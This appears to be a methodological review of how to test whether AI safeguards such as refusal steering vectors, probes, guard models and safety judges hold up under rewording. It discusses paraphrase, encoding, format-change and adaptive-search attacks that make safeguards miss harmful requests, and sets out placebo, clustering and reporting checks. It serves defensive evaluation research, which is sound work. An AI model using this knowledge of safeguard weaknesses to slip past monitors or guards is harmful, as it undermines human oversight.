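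## What an adequate test requires

To test whether a safeguard survives rewording, a researcher makes variants of a set of inputs and compares how the safeguard handles the originals and the variants. Most published tests do part of this well but don't rule out other explanations for a changed verdict. The paraphrase may have altered the meaning, the safeguard may give different answers from run to run, or the underlying model may be unstable with or without the safeguard. An adequate test rules out each of these separately.

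### Match the variants to the claim

A developer might claim that a safeguard works for ordinary users, that it works in formats nobody has tried yet, or that it holds against someone trying to defeat it. Testing each claim requires different input variants.

A test of ordinary use should include variants that resemble what users write, in roughly the same proportions. If users often make typos and paste in long documents, the test should include both. Paraphrases from a language model are a convenient substitute, but they are usually cleaner than real prompts. Liu and Chu found that typos moved activations more than synonyms did.

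To test performance on unseen formats, the developer should group variants into families, such as paraphrases, typos, JSON, code and translations, and keep whole families out of development. Holding back some paraphrases while training on others tests only new examples of a familiar kind. Le and Le had this problem when they rebuilt their vectors, because the same three tools reworded both the training and the test questions. Repeating the test with a different family left out each time shows how much the result depends on which family is left out. Even then, good results on an unseen data format give little reason to expect good results on a request written as a poem.

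Kramár and colleagues separated their test data from their training and validation data more thoroughly than most. They kept long prompts, narrative attacks and known attack templates out of both the training data and the validation data used to set the threshold. For short harmless prompts, they used only non-coding prompts for validation and only coding prompts for the final test. This stops a developer from tuning the threshold to the test, but it makes failures harder to explain because topic, source and format can all change at once.

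To show that an intervention withstands attackers, someone has to search for failures in the finished system and learn from each attempt, which a fixed list of old attacks doesn't allow. The narrative prompts that Kramár and colleagues call "Adaptive Red Teaming" don't meet this standard either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each one in a single attempt. An earlier version told the attacking model whether it had succeeded and let it try again, but this worked no better, perhaps because the feedback was of little use or the model was poor at using it. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who argue that doing so is extremely challenging and perhaps impossible.

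### Check that the meaning and label survive

A safeguard is right to stop flagging a harmful request if rewording has made it harmless. Each variant therefore needs to be checked, preferably by someone who doesn't know how the safeguard responded, to confirm that the rewording hasn't changed whether the request is harmful. A reviewer who knows that a variant changed the verdict may look harder for a reason to reject it.

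Some format changes can be checked exactly, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger did by using a parser on tool calls written as code. They reported excluding 418 of 7,182 agent actions because the original arguments weren't readable as JSON.

Checking the sentence versions needed more judgement. Language models tried to recover the original call from each of 1,921 sentences, and at least one model failed on 185 of them. Another model reviewed these 185 sentences, accepting 183, repaired one and rejected one, because nearly all the failures were the checkers' own mistakes, such as treating a full stop as part of an argument. A strict automatic filter would have discarded almost 10% of the sentences, nearly all of them unnecessarily. However, no person reviewed the 185 cases, so the final check also depended on a language model.

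Filtering can also bias a test, because the wordings a checker finds doubtful may be the unusual ones on which a safeguard is most likely to fail. Researchers should report how many variants they dropped from each family and show whether the result changes when they put the doubtful ones back.

After finalizing the results, Schwarz ran a similar check on the labels by having a language model label all 900 requests in the matched pairs without access to the manual labels or the probe scores. Its labels agreed with 94.2% of the manual ones. Dropping disputed pairs left 432 of the 450 pairs under a lenient rule and 402 under a strict one, and no AUROC changed by more than 0.024. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on the disputed labels, although a second human reviewer might have disagreed about other pairs.

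### Measure how much verdicts move by chance

Placebo changes like Demirkiran and Ernstberger's show how much of a shift is background noise. In their main test, Llama 4 Maverick changed 6.8% of its AgentDojo verdicts when the actions were presented as shell commands, but it also changed 4.2% when the only difference was an extra entry in the list of tools. Subtracting the placebo rate leaves an effect of 2.6 percentage points for the shell form, less than half the original figure.

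A test should use as many placebo versions of each input as real variants. If a guard changes its verdict at random on 1% of inputs, about 9.6% of originals will show at least one change over ten independent attempts. A flip rate that counts any change among ten paraphrases should therefore be compared with the rate for ten placebo versions, because a single placebo would understate the guard's noise.

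### Freeze the safeguard before testing it

The developer should fix the vector, layer, strength and threshold before seeing the variants, along with the main measure and the rules for excluding data. A developer who adjusts the threshold afterwards is no longer testing the safeguard that users will get.

In their steering benchmark, *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) fix each method's strength before the main tests. They choose the value that best raises the probability of the desired answer on held-out questions from several datasets. If several values do about equally well, they prefer one whose neighbouring values also work to an isolated peak. They use that strength in every later test, with the same vector and layer.

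A developer can also tune to the test by accident through random variation in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The version that did best on the test data was often much better than the one they kept, but identifying it required the test answers. Reporting that version would have overstated what a developer could achieve.

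Resetting the threshold afterwards can still be useful as a separate experiment. The developer should choose the new threshold on one set of original inputs and test it on another, keeping all versions of each original in the same set. Otherwise the developer would be tuning the threshold on close copies of the test inputs.

### Reword harmless inputs and compare pairs

Each family should include harmless inputs in the same wording or format, ideally with some on the same topics as the harmful ones. Otherwise a guard that blocked everything in JSON would get a perfect score.

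Comparing each variant with its own original reveals changes that cancel out in the totals. Llama 4 Maverick's false-positive rate on AgentDojo rose by only 1.5 points under the shell form, a net increase of 13 blocked steps out of 868 harmless ones. But the model blocked 36 steps that it had allowed as JSON and allowed about 23 that it had blocked. Someone using an agent with this guard would find the same harmless action sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked, depending on how the agent writes it.

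The choice of denominator can also distort the result. Le and Le's search skipped questions on which steering had already failed, but their attack success rate divides the successes by all the test questions. If steering worked on only 20 of 100 questions and the search defeated all 20, the attack success rate would be 20%, and a vector that barely worked would look robust. Researchers should report how often the safeguard failed on the original inputs and, separately, how often it failed on variants of the inputs it had handled correctly.

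### Count originals, not variants

A test with 100 originals and ten paraphrases of each has 1,000 verdicts, but paraphrases of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Kohli's formula for effective votes also applies here. If the verdicts for one original have an average correlation of 0.5, its ten variants count as about 1.8 independent inputs, so the 1,000 verdicts equal about 182. For a miss rate of 10%, the standard error is then about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if all 1,000 were independent. Adding originals helps much more than adding paraphrases, since even an unlimited number of paraphrases would bring the effective total only to 200.

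A clustered bootstrap accounts for the correlation between variants of the same original without having to estimate it. The researcher draws 100 originals at random with replacement, keeps all the variants of each one drawn, and recalculates the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Demirkiran and Ernstberger resampled whole agent runs because steps from the same run share a history. Schwarz resampled matched pairs of requests.

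### Check the judge and the scoring code

A guard returns a label, but a test of steering usually needs a judge to decide whether the model refused or gave a harmful reply. Researchers often use a language model as the judge, and it may itself be sensitive to wording. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that small changes, such as in the style of the replies, could raise a safety judge's false-negative rate by up to 0.24 on the same dataset.

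An error of that size could create a false difference between originals and variants. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 20% of both sets of prompts, but the variants lead it to write in another style. If the judge misses 10% of harmful replies in the first style and 34% in the second, the measured rates will be 18% and 13.2%, and rewording would appear to make the model safer.

Judges can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that an attack that generates many candidates can accumulate a judge's false positives. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of safe replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, about a third of originals whose 20 variants all receive safe replies will still show at least one "failure". Human reviewers should therefore recheck the failures behind any such figure and a random sample of the passes.

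The judge needs its own placebo test. Schwarz showed a language model each matched pair of requests twice, swapping their order the second time. At least one of the model's answers changed in 49 of the 450 cases. In a steering test, running the judge twice on the same replies, or on replies with trivial edits, would measure similar instability.

Ordinary programming errors matter too, as they did for Mitra. A simple precaution is to run the scoring program on a few replies with known answers, including a refusal and a harmful reply in every format. Replies the program can't read should have their own category.

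### Separate the safeguard's effect from the model's

A steering test needs four measurements, one each for the original inputs and their variants, with and without steering. The figures in this invented example are refusal rates for harmful requests.

| | Originals | Variants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| With steering | 95% | 70% | −25 points |
| Added by steering | 35 points | 30 points | −5 points |
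| Share of remaining harmful answers prevented | 88% | 50% | −38 points |

Protection falls by 25 points when the wording changes. A decline in the model's own refusals accounts for 20 of those points. Only the other 5 are attributable to the steering vector, whose added effect falls from 35 points to 30.

But the last row is less favourable to steering. Without steering, 40% of the original requests drew a harmful answer, so steering could add at most 40 points. On the variants it had 60 points of room and added fewer. Measured in log-odds, its effect falls by about half, from 2.5 to 1.3. No single scale is correct for every purpose, so researchers should publish all four rates and let readers calculate the effect they need.

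The 5-point change is also harder to measure than the 25-point one. If each of the four rates came from a different set of 100 prompts, the standard error of the 5-point change would be about 8.6 points. Using the same original prompts for all four rates usually reduces this error, but a small test may still be too imprecise to show whether steering lost any of its effect.

Averages can conceal inputs that steering pushes the wrong way, so researchers should also report the share of such inputs, as Braun does.

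FaithSteer-BENCH shows what can go wrong without the unsteered scores. Ding and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the steered score on changed prompts by the steered score on the originals, and they base the verdict on the worst change. The next table gives their results for contrastive activation addition on multiple-choice refusal questions. Each score is the average probability of the desired answer. Encoding the text was the worst change for all four models.

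| Model | Original, unsteered | Original, steered | Encoded, steered | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |

Only Gemma passed the robustness test, but all four models scored about 0.5 on the encoded text, roughly what guessing between two answers would give. Gemma retained the largest share of its steered score mainly because that score was the lowest to begin with. If these models can't read the encoded text, they would probably also score about 0.5 without steering, and the vector would be adding nothing to any of their scores. The main results don't include unsteered scores on the changed prompts, so they can't show whether this is the case.

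A harmful request that a detector misses does little harm if the model refuses it anyway. Karne accounted for this by looking separately at requests that the chat model answered. A test of the full system should report both the detector's misses and the share of harmful requests that get past the detector and receive a harmful answer.

### Average, worst of k and searched worst case

The average failure rate is the share of all variants on which the safeguard fails. It is the most useful figure for ordinary users, provided the variants resemble what they write. The worst-of-k rate is the share of originals for which at least one of k variants fails. If each variant fails independently with probability f, this rate is

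1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of flipping the label, ten paraphrases will flip 40% of originals at least once. Similarly, if a safety intervention has an independent 1% chance of missing each attempt, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one miss. The label flip rate in *Guarding the Meaning* is a worst-of-k figure, so comparing it with another study's flip rate makes sense only if both used the same number of paraphrases.

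Dependence between variants can greatly change the result. In every row of the next table, the average flip rate is 5% and each original has ten variants.

| How the flips are distributed | Originals with at least one flip |
|---|---|
| Either all ten variants of an original flip or none do | 5% |
| One original in ten has a 50% chance of a flip on each variant, and the others never flip | 10% |
| Every variant flips independently | 40% |
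| No original has more than one flip | 50% |

Real results probably fall between the first and third rows, because some requests are harder for a safeguard than others. Researchers can measure the pattern directly by reporting the worst-of-k rate for several values of k, such as 1, 5 and 10.

Dependence between trials weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, so zero failures in 100 trials still allows a true rate of about 3%. But if the 100 trials were ten paraphrases of each of ten requests, and each set of paraphrases always succeeded or failed together, they would count as only ten independent trials, and the limit would be 26%. The same reasoning applies to false positives. Three of Schwarz's main probes flagged none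 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, which allows a true rate of up to 1.5% on similar prompts, using a slightly stricter interval.

No such formula gives the searched worst case, because a search uses each result to choose what to try next. The outcome depends on the number of attempts and on whether the attacker sees the detector's score, only its verdict, or nothing. Researchers should report both and show how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. They should also run the same search without the safeguard, a comparison that Le and Le didn't report. A search that finds nothing is evidence that the safeguard withstands attackers with similar skill and resources, but a better search may still succeed.

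### Failures too rare for a small test

Even a low failure rate matters when a product has many users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, estimates risk from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces an unwanted behaviour. A query with a 1-in-500 chance of a harmful answer will almost always pass if the tester runs it once, but its elicitation probability shows that the model can fail. Jones and colleagues apply extreme-value statistics to the highest probabilities in the test set to forecast how the risk grows as users send more queries than the test contained.

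The forecast depends on the test queries resembling later ones. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past usage or a small beta test, and updating the forecast during deployment. This suits claims about ordinary use, but works less well for a new format that changes the distribution of queries or an attacker who looks for unusual ones. They also discuss searching directly for rare failures, and recommend weighing the different assumptions behind the two approaches.

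A similar method might work for detectors, using how close each harmful input's score comes to the threshold. Two guards that each catch all 1,000 harmful variants could differ greatly in how many they nearly miss. But the forecast would need checking against a larger set, because scores near the threshold may not predict how often a guard misses more unusual wordings.

### How the main studies compare

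None of the main studies covers every part of the protocol, and several were designed to answer other questions.

| Study | What changed | Useful features | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanova | Language of harmful requests | Answer rates with and without the English refusal vector | More than one model; translation checks by speakers of all three languages |
| Le and Le | Words and letters, chosen by search | Fixed vector and layer; gain measured against the unsteered model on the same rewording | The same search without steering; human checks of meaning |
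| Ding and colleagues | Roles, templates and encoding | Strength fixed in advance; average and worst results | Unsteered scores on changed prompts in the main robustness results |
| Goyal and Daumé | Disguises around harmful requests | Plain, disguised and harmless requests, with and without steering | Ordinary paraphrases; a search against the steered model |
| *Guarding the Meaning* | Wording and style of replies | Several paraphrases per reply; four styles kept out of training | Reworded user prompts; a reliable check on automatic paraphrases |
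| Karne | Directness of requests | Threshold set on ordinary prompts; harmless prompts in the same wordings | Indirect versions that keep every part of the original aim |
| Demirkiran and Ernstberger | Form of an agent's action | Exact checks for code; placebos; paired results; a protocol fixed in advance | Several styles of each form; an attacker who adapts |
| Schwarz | Harmful or harmless purpose on the same topic | Fixed threshold; matched pairs; an audit of the labels | Ordinary paraphrases of each request; an attacker who adapts |
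| Kramár and colleagues | Prompt length, conversation and narrative style | Whole families kept out of training and validation; difficult harmless prompts | Verdict changes for each original |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Whatever human attackers chose | A long search against the full system | Paired ordinary rewordings in the main results |

Demirkiran and Ernstberger come closest to a complete test of format changes, and their design would be a good starting point for others. Testing ordinary paraphrases to the same standard would take more human work, because no parser can confirm that two sentences mean the same thing.

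### A minimum reporting list

This list is an original synthesis of the requirements above, not an established standard. A published test of a safeguard's robustness to rewording should include:

- the claim under test: ordinary use, unseen formats or resistance to an attacker who adapts
- the number of originals, the number of variants of each, and the families kept out of development
- how the researchers checked meaning and labels, and how many variants they removed from each family
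- the vector, layer, strength and threshold, where they apply, and when the researchers fixed them
- results for harmful and harmless inputs in every family, at the threshold the product will use
- verdict changes in each direction between originals and variants, alongside the same figures for placebo changes
- results with and without the intervention on both originals and variants, or, for a detector, how often the model gave harmful answers to the inputs it missed
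- intervals that treat each original and its variants as one unit
- the judge's error rates on originals and variants, and the number of replies that the scoring program couldn't read
- the average failure rate and the worst-of-k rate, with k stated
- for any search, the number of attempts, what the attacker could see, and the result of the same search without the safeguard
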